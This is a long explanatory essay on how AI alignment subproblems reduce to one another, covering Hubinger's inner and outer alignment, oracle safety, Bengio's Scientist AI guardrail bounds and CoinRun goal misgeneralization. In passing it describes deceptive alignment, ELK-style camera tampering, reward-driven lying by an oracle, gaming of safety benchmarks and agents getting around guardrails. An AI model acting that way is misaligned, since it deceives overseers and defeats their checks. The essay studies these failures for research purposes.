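# How AI alignment subproblems relate and reduce to one another

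## What it means for one alignment problem to reduce to another

The introductory text *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines AI alignment as ensuring that AI systems do what people want and continue to do so as they become more capable. This problem is too large to attack all at once, so researchers divide it into subproblems, meaning problems whose solutions should contribute to solving the larger one. A set of subproblems whose solutions would together solve the whole problem is called a decomposition. Much of the field's theoretical writing consists of claims that solving one subproblem would solve another, or that one can't be solved without the other. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) even proposes to "reduce alignment to generalization". "Reduce" has an exact meaning in computer science, but alignment researchers often use it more loosely.

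### The basic subproblems

Suppose the owner of a guesthouse lives abroad and hires a manager. Most of the basic subproblems correspond to something that can go wrong between the two.

Suppose a hotel owner pays the manager a bonus for good reviews, and the manager buys good reviews with free drinks until the business fails. The bonus rewarded the wrong thing, which is a failure of outer alignment, the problem of finding a training objective that rewards what people actually want. Now suppose the owner ties the bonus to long-run profit instead, but profit rose and fell with occupancy throughout the trial season, and the manager has come to care about full rooms. This is a failure of inner alignment, the problem of making the goal a trained system has learned match its training objective. If the manager keeps filling rooms in winter, when full rooms mean losses, that is a failure of objective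 robustness. Objective robustness is the problem of keeping the goal that a system's behaviour serves acceptable in situations unlike its training, regardless of how the system works internally. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, distinguishes inner alignment from objective robustness. Inner alignment applies only to a system that internally pursues a goal of its own, so a system with no such goal can be objective-robust without being inner aligned. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), calls a closely related problem "alignment robustness".

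A deceptively aligned AI system has a different goal from the one intended, but behaves well in training because it recognises that it is being trained. It is like a manager who plans to rob the till but behaves perfectly during the trial period because it is a trial period.

Sometimes the owner cannot find out what the manager knows. The manager may know the boiler is failing while the photographs sent to the owner abroad look fine. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report what it believes rather than what a human would expect to hear. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with a system that plans by predicting camera footage, where some plans would tamper with the cameras so that a catastrophe looks fine on screen. Scalable oversight is the problem of judging and rewarding AI work correctly when people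 cannot check it unaided. An owner who cannot read the accounts might pay a second bookkeeper to look for mistakes in them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar approach for AI, in which a second superhuman system points out flaws in the first one's output.

Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let the people responsible for it correct it, change it or shut it down. A corrigible system allows this even when it is convinced that they are making a mistake.

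A claim about any of these problems may be a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every system or input in a class, not only typical ones. A lift rated for 600 kilograms must hold any load up to that weight, and years of safe trips with ordinary passengers do not prove that it will. ARC makes worst-case assumptions when an algorithm's success at scale would otherwise depend on unknown facts, such as how future systems generalize.

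### Reduction and its direction

Problem A reduces to problem B if some method turns any solution to B into a solution to A. Solving A is then no harder than solving B and carrying out the conversion.

*Reductions* (Mukund, 2015) illustrates this with the staffing of a school. Each teacher is willing to teach certain courses, each course needs one teacher, and no teacher may take more than one course. The task is to fill as many courses as possible. This can be converted into a problem about flow through a network of pipes. One pipe runs from a source to each teacher, one from each teacher to each course that teacher would accept, and one from each course to a drain. Each pipe carries at most one unit. Well-known algorithms find the maximum flow from source to drain, and the flow converts back into a timetable by assigning a teacher to a course wherever a unit runs between them. Only one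 unit can reach each teacher and only one can leave each course, so no teacher gets two courses and no course gets two teachers. A timetable that filled more courses would correspond to a larger flow, so the maximum flow fills as many as possible.

The reduction from matching to maximum flow has a gap, and similar gaps will appear in the alignment cases. A maximum flow could send half a unit from one teacher to each of two courses, but the school can only assign whole teachers. An exercise from UC Berkeley closes this gap with the theorem that, when every capacity is 1, some maximum flow sends either 0 or 1 unit along each edge. When nobody has established the corresponding fact, it is a remaining assumption, which is something the reduction needs to be true but does not itself establish.

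A reduction has two uses. A fast method for B yields a fast method for A, provided the conversion is also fast. And if A is known to be hard, B must be hard as well, because an easy solution to B would give an easy solution to A. The textbook chapter Aalto University's *Reductions* has a neat instance of the second use. Squaring a number looks easier than multiplying two different numbers, but

$$X \times Y = \frac{(X+Y)^2 - (X-Y)^2}{4},$$

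so anyone who can square can also multiply, at the price of two squarings, three additions or subtractions and a division by four. Multiplication reduces to squaring, and squaring therefore cannot be substantially easier than multiplication. The reduction by itself solves neither problem. It only ties the difficulty of one to the difficulty of the other.

The direction of a reduction is easy to get backwards, and slides from the University of Virginia call the term "reduces" confusing. For example, a fully aligned AI would presumably tell its operators what it believes, so a method for building one would also solve ELK. This is a reduction of ELK to alignment. It shows that alignment is at least as hard as ELK, but it doesn't provide a way to turn a solution to ELK into an aligned system, which is what a researcher choosing to work on ELK would want. Hardness results also have limits. In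 *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) collects proofs that verifying alignment properties is computationally intractable in general, but acknowledges that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

Converting a matching problem loses nothing, but machine learning systems make mistakes, so a reduction between learning problems has to keep track of error. In *Learning Reductions that Really Work*, Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues (2015) consider sorting examples into k classes using one yes-or-no predictor per class. If the predictors have average error ε, the combined system can have error up to (k − 1)ε, and refinements lower this only to about kε/2. With a hundred classes and predictors that are right 98% of the time on average, even the refined limit on error is about 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

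The same scheme can fail even when every predictor is as good as possible. Suppose that, in their example, a blurred photograph has a 48% chance of showing a cat, 26% a dog and 26% a fox. Each animal is less than 50% likely, so the best answer to "is it a cat?" is no, and likewise for the dog and the fox. The system must then guess at random, which is wrong two times in three, whereas answering "cat" would be wrong only 52% of the time. The failure comes from the predictors passing on only yes-or-no answers, and it can be fixed by having each one return a probability and choosing the animal with the highest.

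The UK's AI Security Institute, in *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda* (2025), hopes for guarantees that a system behaves as specified with probability 1 − ε. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, but a sufficiently advanced model might choose where they occur. A small ε would then offer little reassurance in a setting where a single failure could be catastrophic.

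### Five weaker relations

Most claims that alignment researchers make about subproblems are not claims of reduction in this sense. Five other relations are common, and claims about them need different evidence.

A decomposition relies on joint sufficiency, meaning that solving every part would solve the whole. The arrows in Hubinger's diagram represent this relation. Outer alignment and objective robustness together imply intent alignment, which is roughly the property that the system's behaviour aims at something acceptable. Adding capability robustness, which is competence at that aim in unfamiliar conditions, is supposed to rule out dangerous actions too. Supporting such a claim requires definitions precise enough for the implication to follow, and a serious search for cases where every part holds but the whole fails. One reviewer of the post suggested a possible case, in which a well-meaning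 AI researcher unwittingly builds a dangerous system. The researcher's aims are fine, and it is unclear in what sense the researcher lacks capability robustness. Even if the implication holds, it doesn't provide a conversion method, because every system with intent alignment and capability robustness could be safe without anyone knowing how to give one system both.

Under alternative sufficiency, solving any one of several subproblems is enough. Each alternative needs its own complete argument, because partial arguments for two alternatives don't combine into a complete one. An and-or graph distinguishes subgoals that are all needed from subgoals that are alternatives. The difference matters for planning. If three independent subproblems each have even odds of being solved, the chance of success is 12.5% when all are needed and 87.5% when one is enough. ARC's map of its research does not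 mark this difference. An arrow on the map means that solving one problem should help with another, and according to a footnote, subproblems sometimes combine "conjunctively" and sometimes "disjunctively".

A subproblem is necessary if the whole problem can't be solved without solving it. UK AISI thinks honesty, at least in some domains, is probably necessary for the safety of superintelligent systems, because a dishonest system could hide safety-relevant facts. It also says that honesty is not sufficient for trusting AI to do alignment research, since an AI researcher could be honest and wrong. An argument for necessity has to cover every possible safe system, and a single safe but dishonest design would refute the claim about honesty. If that claim is true, any method for building safe systems also builds honest ones, so honesty reduces to safety. Showing that a subproblem is necessary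 gives a reason to work on it, but is not evidence that solving it will be enough.

Analogy is an even weaker relation. ARC compares deceptive alignment with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model so that it misbehaves on chosen inputs. In this analogy, a model free of backdoors corresponds to one whose alignment is robust, and a defence against backdoors corresponds to a way of telling normal from abnormal mechanisms inside the model. The comparison alone does not make theorems about backdoors apply to deception. The economist Herbert Simon, writing about complex systems in general, thought the value of a metaphor depends on "whether the similarities the metaphor captures are significant or superficial". Testing an alignment analogy this way means listing the features that a proof about one problem relies on and checking that the other problem has each of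 them.

Observed transfer is the empirical finding that training a system to improve on one problem has also improved it on another. Showing this requires experiments with a proper comparison, repeated across models, and measurements that the training has not distorted. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) points out that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than GPT-4.5. The models differ in many ways besides their training for mathematics, so this comparison cannot show that such training caused the difference. Apparent gains can also mislead, because a model that has learned to recognise a safety test can score better without becoming safer. Deckenbach and colleagues, in work that Großmann cites, fine-tuned models on texts describing evaluation procedures, and the models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety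 benchmarks.

### Why decompose at all

The main argument is that independent subproblems make the search smaller. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagines a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A burglar trying the 100¹⁰ combinations blindly would need fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can do one dial at a time, with about fifty tries per dial and five hundred in all. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* applies the same reasoning to alignment. If the choices inside one subproblem do not affect another, the numbers of possibilities add up, and otherwise they multiply.

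A burglar can crack a safe one dial at a time only if the dials are independent and each one clicks when it is set correctly. *My decomposition* concedes that independence is a feature of the problem, which researchers can't choose. Alignment researchers also seldom get a signal as clear as a click, because, as UK AISI notes, they usually have to evaluate today's models for evidence about future ones.

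Simon's better-known parable is about two watchmakers. One assembles each watch from a thousand parts, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever he stops to answer the telephone. The other builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only a little work at each call. If they are interrupted once in every hundred parts, the first man takes about four thousand times as long per watch. A subproblem with a proved answer is like one of these subassemblies, because someone else can use it later without redoing the work.

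There are also practical reasons to divide alignment into subproblems. UK AISI wants to break alignment proposals into well-defined questions for complexity theorists, game theorists and others who do not currently work on alignment. It finds these questions by sketching safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* separates giving a system the right specification from getting it to generalize correctly, on the grounds that their technical solutions tend to look very different.

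A bad decomposition can make a problem harder, though. Beygelzimer and colleagues give a toy case with three classes at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and predictors that can make only a single cut. One cut easily separates class 1 or class 3 from the rest but cannot separate class 2, so using one predictor per class creates a hard subproblem. Comparing the classes in pairs avoids it. Alex Turner makes a similar criticism of the best-known split in alignment, between inner and outer alignment, in an essay summarised in CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023). Dependence between subproblems can also do harm, because errors propagate and compound when one learning problem is defined by the solution to another.

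How far alignment can be split into separate problems remains unclear. Simon called a system nearly decomposable when its parts interact, but weakly enough that each behaves almost independently in the short run. UK AISI describes most of the open questions in its agenda as modular, but also calls the dependencies between research areas hard to spot and incompletely understood. Both descriptions can be true, but poorly understood dependencies are a reason for caution about treating the questions as modular.

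### Which alignment?

A reduction needs a definite A, and "alignment" names several. Jha and colleagues find three ideals in the literature:

| Ideal | What has to be aligned | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Measurable behaviour of a system | Falling short of what its developers want |
| Social judiciousness | Systems in the setting where people use them | Creating or worsening undesirable social trends |
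| Takeover avoidance | What very advanced systems optimize for | Optimizing for undesirable effects in the world |

A recommender that maximizes clicks exactly as its designers wished can succeed on the first row and fail on the second. Reducing hallucinations helps with misinformation, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that this also makes a misaligned system more competent. *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* makes another distinction, between making AI do what its owner intends, good or bad, and choosing goals that lead to good outcomes.

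Even a technical-sounding term like "intent alignment" can be ambiguous. ARC uses it to mean that a system is trying to do what its operators want, while Hubinger defines it by whether the system takes actions that people in general would judge dangerous. A system that faithfully serves a criminal operator is aligned by ARC's definition but not by Hubinger's. Scale also matters, because Großmann argues that individually aligned systems can still form harmful collectives. If so, a result about one model would be weak evidence about a society of them.

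For each reduction, we therefore need to specify exactly what A and B are, how a solution to B becomes a solution to A, how much computation and human effort the conversion takes, how much error it introduces, and which assumptions remain. For example, UK AISI suggests that honest systems could prevent harm because people could ask them whether a proposed action might cause any. Here A is avoiding harmful actions and B is honesty. The conversion is to ask before each action and hold back if the answer is yes, which takes one query per action. It still assumes that the system knows the answer, that the question covers the harm in question, and that somebody acts on the reply.

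## Whether a safe question-answering AI is as hard to build as a safe agent

Asking an honest system whether an action would cause harm helps only if someone can build a system that is safe to ask. An early argument holds that a safe "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, is no easier to build than a safe agent, which acts on its own. The argument concerns Friendly AI, an older term for an advanced AI that shares human values and acts on them. In *Fai-Complete*, Alex_Altair, Costanza R and Sotala call a problem FAI-complete if solving it is equivalent to creating Friendly AI. They attribute to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute the claim that every safe design for a superintelligence is FAI-complete.

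Building a safe oracle (a question-answering AI) and building a Friendly AI are equivalent problems only if solving either one would let us solve the other. A Friendly AI could presumably answer questions, so it could serve as a safe oracle. The dispute is about whether a safe oracle would let us build a Friendly AI.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) disputes the common claim that an oracle needs no goals because it only answers questions. He argues that almost no arrangement of a computer's memory produces superintelligent answers, so finding one that does takes a powerful search. That search has to plan what information to gather, pick one answer out of all the possible ones and improve the system's own code. People overlook this because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal.

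He then argues that such a powerful search is dangerous unless it shares human values, even if its only aim is to answer questions. It might fill the universe with tiny users asking easy questions. A rule against side effects doesn't help, because even a spinning hard drive affects things outside the computer through gravity. The rule would have to specify which effects matter, and that depends on human values.

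The last step is that even a true answer can lead to disaster, so a safe oracle would have to foresee the effects of its answers and weigh them as people would. Such an oracle would know what people ought to ask, and Yudkowsky wonders why it would need anyone to ask it. He concludes that an oracle must be FAI-complete if people can ask it "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" Alex_Altair and colleagues shorten the question to "What should I do?"

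This last step does reduce creating Friendly AI to building an oracle that answers the question about code correctly, because anyone with such an oracle could ask it the question and run the code. Building the oracle is therefore at least as hard as creating Friendly AI. The reduction doesn't show that either is hard, so the pessimistic conclusion depends on a separate belief that Friendly AI is very hard.

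The earlier steps are claims of necessity, so they would have to hold for every possible oracle. Yudkowsky says that getting a system to answer questions the way its programmers meant is itself a big Friendly AI problem, but he doesn't say that nobody could build an oracle.

### Tools and nannies

A tool AI is supposed to be "just a calculator" that makes no independent decisions. Holden Karnofsky, its best-known defender, argued that an agent already contains a tool that ranks the options, plus a step that carries out the top one. If that step were removed, people could read the ranking and decide for themselves. *Fai-Complete* replies that a tool still has to make complex choices, such as how many resources to use and how to present an answer so that it is both accurate and understandable. Because many of the possible choices would be catastrophic, the paper argues, the tool needs everything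 a friendly AI needs.

The conclusion that a safe tool is as hard to build as a friendly AI is too strong. Operators can cap a tool's computing power without teaching it any values, and avoiding a list of catastrophes may require much less than knowing what is right. The argument also doesn't show how to turn a safe tool into a friendly AI, so it doesn't establish that the two problems are equivalent.

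Ben Goertzel proposed a "nanny AI", a moderately superhuman system that would prevent or delay more advanced AI. According to Alex_Altair and colleagues, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon answered that building one could require solving all the same problems as building Friendly AI. This is plausible, since a nanny would have to act in the world and hold power over people for years. But the claim is hedged, and it is again about which subproblems are necessary.

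### Oracles that answer only factual questions

Yudkowsky's reduction needs an oracle that can answer a question about what is right, so it doesn't apply to one that can only estimate, say, whether a compound binds to a protein. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* argued similarly that the first oracles would probably forecast future observations from past ones, and that it isn't obvious how to ask them Yudkowsky's question.

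Factual questions are hard to separate from value-laden ones, though. "Would these thousand people approve of this program after studying it for a year?" is a factual question, and someone could ask the oracle about one program after another until it answered yes. But this conversion is weaker than Yudkowsky's, because the people could be misled into approving a program.

Another commenter imagined a system that takes in data, updates a huge probability distribution and halts, like an elaborate file-compression program. People would read probabilities off it, and it would have no reason to acquire resources. Yudkowsky answered that if the system searched through arbitrary programs for good predictors, it might find a dangerous AI. The commenter accepted that this could be a problem and suggested simpler statistical methods instead, while admitting that these might fall short of a true oracle.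 They still disagreed about whether a predictor can be powerful enough to matter without a search that might produce something with goals.

Defenders can also make the more modest claim that oracles, even if hard to build, are safer than free agents. FAI-completeness doesn't contradict this. *Fai-Complete* notes that a fully free agent need not be easier to create than an oracle, a tool or a nanny. Yudkowsky said he reconsidered the idea every year or so and asked how much safety it would add.

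Even purely factual answers can change the world. Suppose voters trust an oracle so much that they elect whichever candidate it predicts will win. A forecast for any candidate would then come true, so the oracle can't choose between forecasts by their accuracy, and whatever else determines its choice also determines who governs.

### Building an agent from a predictor

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, wants to build a safe agent from an oracle. His proposal, Scientist AI, starts with a predictor that has no goals. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that honesty would bring safety, so that "we can reduce the problem to how we train a system to be honest". Bengio and Yudkowsky agree that a good enough oracle could be turned into an agent, but they disagree about how hard the oracle is to build.

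*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data presents most text as something somebody said, and uses a separate format for facts such as measurements and proved theorems. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the predictor has to explain why they wrote it. "The Earth is flat" must be among the candidate explanations, but a false belief shared by a group may explain the texts better. Users then ask their questions in the factual format, which is meant to get the predictor's own estimate instead of an imitation of what a person would say. The argument for the predictor's accuracy covers only claims that are definitely true or false, and it doesn't guarantee that the predictor will find moral truths. Scientist AI is therefore close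 to the factual oracle that Yudkowsky's reduction doesn't cover.

In response to the worry about goals, Bengio says earlier researchers assumed that an oracle would learn by reinforcement learning, with rewards for accurate predictions in the future. Such a system could gain by lying now to obtain more computing power, or by making the world easier to predict, for example by getting everyone killed. Scientist AI's training rewards only how well a predictor explains a fixed set of past data, and never favours a predictor because of what its answers cause. In the election example, the question would include the assumption that a particular forecast has been published, which leaves one right answer for each forecast. If several forecasts would come true, ordinary code outside the predictor chooses between them using criteria that people can inspect.

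The first conversion turns the predictor into a guardrail. Before an action, the surrounding code queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the action, and blocks the action if the increase reaches a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The second conversion turns the predictor into an agent, with code that also queries it for the probability that each action will achieve the user's goal and uses these probabilities to choose an action.

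### What the bounds guarantee

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, proved an early bound for guardrails. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. Listening to the most pessimistic member would be safe but paralysing, so the guardrail listens to the most pessimistic member who is still credible. A theory counts as credible if its current probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and every theory ranked above it. If τ* is the true theory, H is harm and x is the situation and proposed action, then

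$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*) \le \max_{\text{credible } \tau} P(H \mid x, \tau)$$

at every time step, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is smaller than δ times the probability the system gave to τ* at the start. If that probability was one in a million and the designers want 99% confidence, α must be below one in a hundred million. The guardrail then has to heed some very far-fetched theories.

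An experiment tested this caution with an agent that repeatedly chose among ten slot machines. The game ended in an explosion if a payout was too high. There were 1,024 equally likely theories of how the machines paid, so 90% confidence requires α below about 0.0001. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most of the reward. With α near one, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the theories.

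The bound also assumes that the true theory is on the committee. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that checking this for a system deployed in the open world means checking that its model of the world is adequate, which was the original safety problem. Bengio and colleagues note that, when the data points are independent, belief can still settle on the theories closest to the truth, but the theory that best fits the observations may be wrong about harm. For example, "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" predict the same data until someone tampers with the records. After that, the data favour "harm was recorded", which is the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering as a harm, so that the guardrail can block the first attempt.

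The 2026 paper asks a different question, which is how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor in the first place. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm too far above the risk of never answering. Bengio and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

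If randomly initialized predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group. C_bad is the most that training can multiply such a fraction. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group, and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the risk of training a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

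The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether the two numbers are small. The paper argues that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. A mental-health chatbot might need its guardrail to miss 100 dangerous turns with each of 100 users. If each miss had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This calculation is an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The illustration is weak evidence, because a single blind spot about slow emotional manipulation could cause all ten thousand misses. The paper acknowledges that nobody can directly compute either number in practice, and that testing can refute a claim that R_shell is small but cannot establish it.

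Several other assumptions remain. The theorem measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so it doesn't cover hazards that can't be inferred from that data. Withholding an answer has to be the safe default, and many individually acceptable risks must not add up to a large one. People also have to specify the harm. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that clever oracle proposals tend to hide the hard problem in their second step, and Bengio and colleagues write that specifying harm robustly enough to withstand optimization would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". But they argue that the specification can be imperfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the predictor can consider several readings of an ambiguous description.

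That reply is less convincing when a capable agent is searching for actions that the guardrail will allow. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the fully adversarial case is "hopeless", since a separately trained agent could find a way around any imperfect guardrail. This is a problem for the nearest application, attaching the predictor to agents that other companies have trained. His long-term answer is to have one network both propose and judge actions, and to train it not to exploit questions on which its harm estimates are unreliable. He says similar mathematics will cover such an agent, but the July 2026 paper leaves misuse and the safety of agents built on the predictor out of scope, so it offers no guarantee for the second conversion. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* adds that no theorem about training can stop someone from giving a safe predictor a dangerous goal.

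### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. The July paper sets requirements for converting the training data but gives no complete algorithm for doing so. That month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. In November, Be Giant described the system as still being built.

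The guarantees require training from scratch, which is expensive. Bengio plans to start with small models. He also plans to fine-tune existing models, hoping to make them measurably more honest, but these models would not have the guarantees. A guardrail as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double the computation required. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

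## Splitting alignment into outer and inner alignment

Bengio and colleagues had to answer whether their predictor's training objective rewards the right thing, and whether training on that objective could still produce something dangerous. The best-known decomposition of alignment treats these questions as two subproblems, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named outer alignment and inner alignment.

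### Where the split came from

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well by some standard it contains. A bottle cap holds water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A trained neural network might resemble the bottle cap, or it might run a search of its own. A network that runs its own search is called a mesa-optimizer, and the standard it uses is called its mesa-objective. The objective that the programmers train the network on is called the base objective.

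The mesa-objective can differ from the base objective without anyone noticing during training. Suppose an agent learns to run mazes where every door is red, and gets a reward for reaching a door. Heading for doors and heading for red things earn the same reward. In a later maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the agent might navigate skilfully to the furniture.

Inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term, thought people would need to solve it, in addition to outer alignment, only if they couldn't reliably keep mesa-optimizers from arising.

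Hubinger's diagram in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* also has an arrow from inner alignment to objective robustness, so outer and inner alignment together give intent alignment. They don't guarantee competence, so a system with a good goal could still pursue it disastrously. In this scheme, training a model to maximize paperclips is an outer alignment failure. Deceptive alignment is an inner alignment failure if the deceptive system is a mesa-optimizer.

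The post defines an objective as outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned. A commenter objected that a model could score perfectly by memorizing the answers to a finite training set, which would not make it intent aligned. Hubinger replied that optimal performance means giving the best answer to every input the model ever receives, including after deployment. Outer alignment in this sense is a property of an idealized training process that never has to generalize. Real training covers only some situations, and all the difficulties this causes belong to the other subproblems.

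### Two routes on one graph

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, redrew Hubinger's diagram in 2021 as an and-or graph. In an and-or graph, lines run from each goal to its subgoals, and an arc across several lines means that those subgoals are sufficient together. A goal can have several arcs, one for each alternative set of subgoals. For example, a traveller can reach Edinburgh with a ticket and a running train, or with a car and a full tank of petrol. One arc joins the ticket to the train and another joins the car to the petrol, which shows that a ticket and a full tank are not sufficient together.

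The goal at the top of Demski's graph is that the system behaves acceptably. On the objective-focused route, developers choose an objective that matches what people want and give the system an internal goal that matches the objective. The system's own goal is then aligned with people, which is how Demski defines intent alignment. If the system is also good at achieving that goal in many circumstances, it behaves acceptably.

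On the generalization-focused route, developers first make sure the system behaves well in the situations that training covers. They then need it to keep doing well on the training objective in other situations, which requires both objective robustness and capability robustness.

| | Objective-focused route | Generalization-focused route |
|---|---|---|
| Outer part | The training objective matches what people want | The training objective matches what people want in the situations training covers |
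| Inner part | The system has an internal goal that matches the training objective | The goal that the system's behaviour serves matches the training objective, even in new situations |
| Capability part | The system achieves its internal goal in varied situations | The system achieves the goal its behaviour serves in varied situations |
| What combines first | Outer and inner | Inner and capability |

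Demski called the two versions of each part "pseudo-equivalent". For the inner and capability parts, the two versions imply each other only if the system has an internal goal and is capable enough for its behaviour to reflect that goal. A network that relies on thousands of rules of thumb might meet the conditions on the right without having an internal goal to check against those on the left. The outer versions differ because an objective that is right everywhere is also right in training, but one that is right in training may be wrong elsewhere. Demski argued that this difference shouldn't matter much, because an objective affects a system only through training.

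Combining a condition from one route with a condition from the other may not be enough for alignment. For example, a system could have intent alignment from one route and robustness from the other, yet still do harm because it is bad at achieving its benevolent internal goal and very good at achieving a harmful training objective.

The objective-focused route requires a system to have an internal goal, but many researchers would count a system with no inner optimizer as a success. Widening the definition of inner alignment to include such systems would also make a bottle cap inner aligned, since it has no inner optimizer either.

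The generalization-focused route makes no assumption about internal goals and can draw on existing statistical learning theory, as the recent Aligned-PAC learning framework does. But Demski noticed that this route uses the training objective twice. Objective robustness depends on what the objective favours in situations outside training, where the objective has no influence on the system. After a discussion with readers, Demski loosened the requirement so that the goal the behaviour serves only has to generalize "acceptably". This also weakens the conclusion, because the system need not pursue the right goal as long as it does nothing terrible.

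One of those readers suggested ways to meet the looser requirement. Developers could search for inputs that make the system misbehave and train against them, or let a group of models act only when all agree. They could also retrain often enough that the world changes little between rounds. Some debate proposals also rely on continued training as a substitute for inner alignment. The reader acknowledged that these measures give no formal guarantee.

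### Whether alignment is transitive

Inferring intent alignment from outer and inner alignment assumes that alignment is transitive, meaning that if the internal goal is aligned with the training objective and the objective is aligned with people, then the internal goal is aligned with people. Some relations, such as being taller than someone, are transitive, but others, such as friendship, are not. Ann may be a friend of Ben, and Ben a friend of Cara, without Ann and Cara having met.

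As Hubinger defines them, inner and outer alignment don't together guarantee that a system behaves well. Inner alignment means that perfect pursuit of the internal goal does nothing bad by the standard of the training objective, but outer alignment concerns only systems that are optimal by that standard. Suppose a guesthouse owner knows that a manager who maximized long-run profit would run the place well. The actual manager makes a respectable profit and skips the boiler inspections. Nothing the manager does is bad by the standard of profit, but what the owner knows about perfect profit-maximizers doesn't apply to this manager. The gap would close if "aligned" meant "identical", but Hubinger's definitions avoid that mistake. As Demski points out, a robot aligned with people who like coffee shouldn't want to drink coffee itself.

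Approximation weakens the chain further. Suppose the manager faces 100 decisions. The bonus favours what the owner wants in 95 of them, and the manager prefers what the bonus favours in 95 of them. If the five exceptions in each group are different decisions, the manager may do what the owner wants in only 90. In general, if the outer link fails in a fraction ε₁ of cases and the inner link in a fraction ε₂,

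$$\text{guaranteed agreement} = 1 - \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2.$$

A chain of ten links at 95% would guarantee only 50%. The true figure is higher if the errors overlap or cancel, but we can't assume they will.

Even the 90% holds only if both figures describe the same decisions. If the owner checked the bonus against summer bookings and watched the manager in winter, the two figures can't be combined. The count also weights all decisions equally, although one of the ten exceptions may be the decision whether to call the fire brigade.

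One reformulation makes the chain valid by allowing for imperfect optimization in the outer problem. The outer problem is to find a way of scoring systems so that every nearly optimal system is desirable, and the inner problem is to find a nearly optimal system. Solving both gives a desirable system, however it works internally. But the scoring becomes much harder, because it has to account for everything a system would do, including in rare situations that never come up in training, and this requires a formal model of the world.

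### A correct reward and a wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents earned 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was exactly what the researchers wanted. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

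Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agents kept their skills in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal. Other games gave similar results. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in another maze was tested with a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of the trials that the researchers counted. A third game rewarded agents for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the test, where the agents tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worth nothing.

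Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to cope with coins placed anywhere.

A success rate alone can hide the failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

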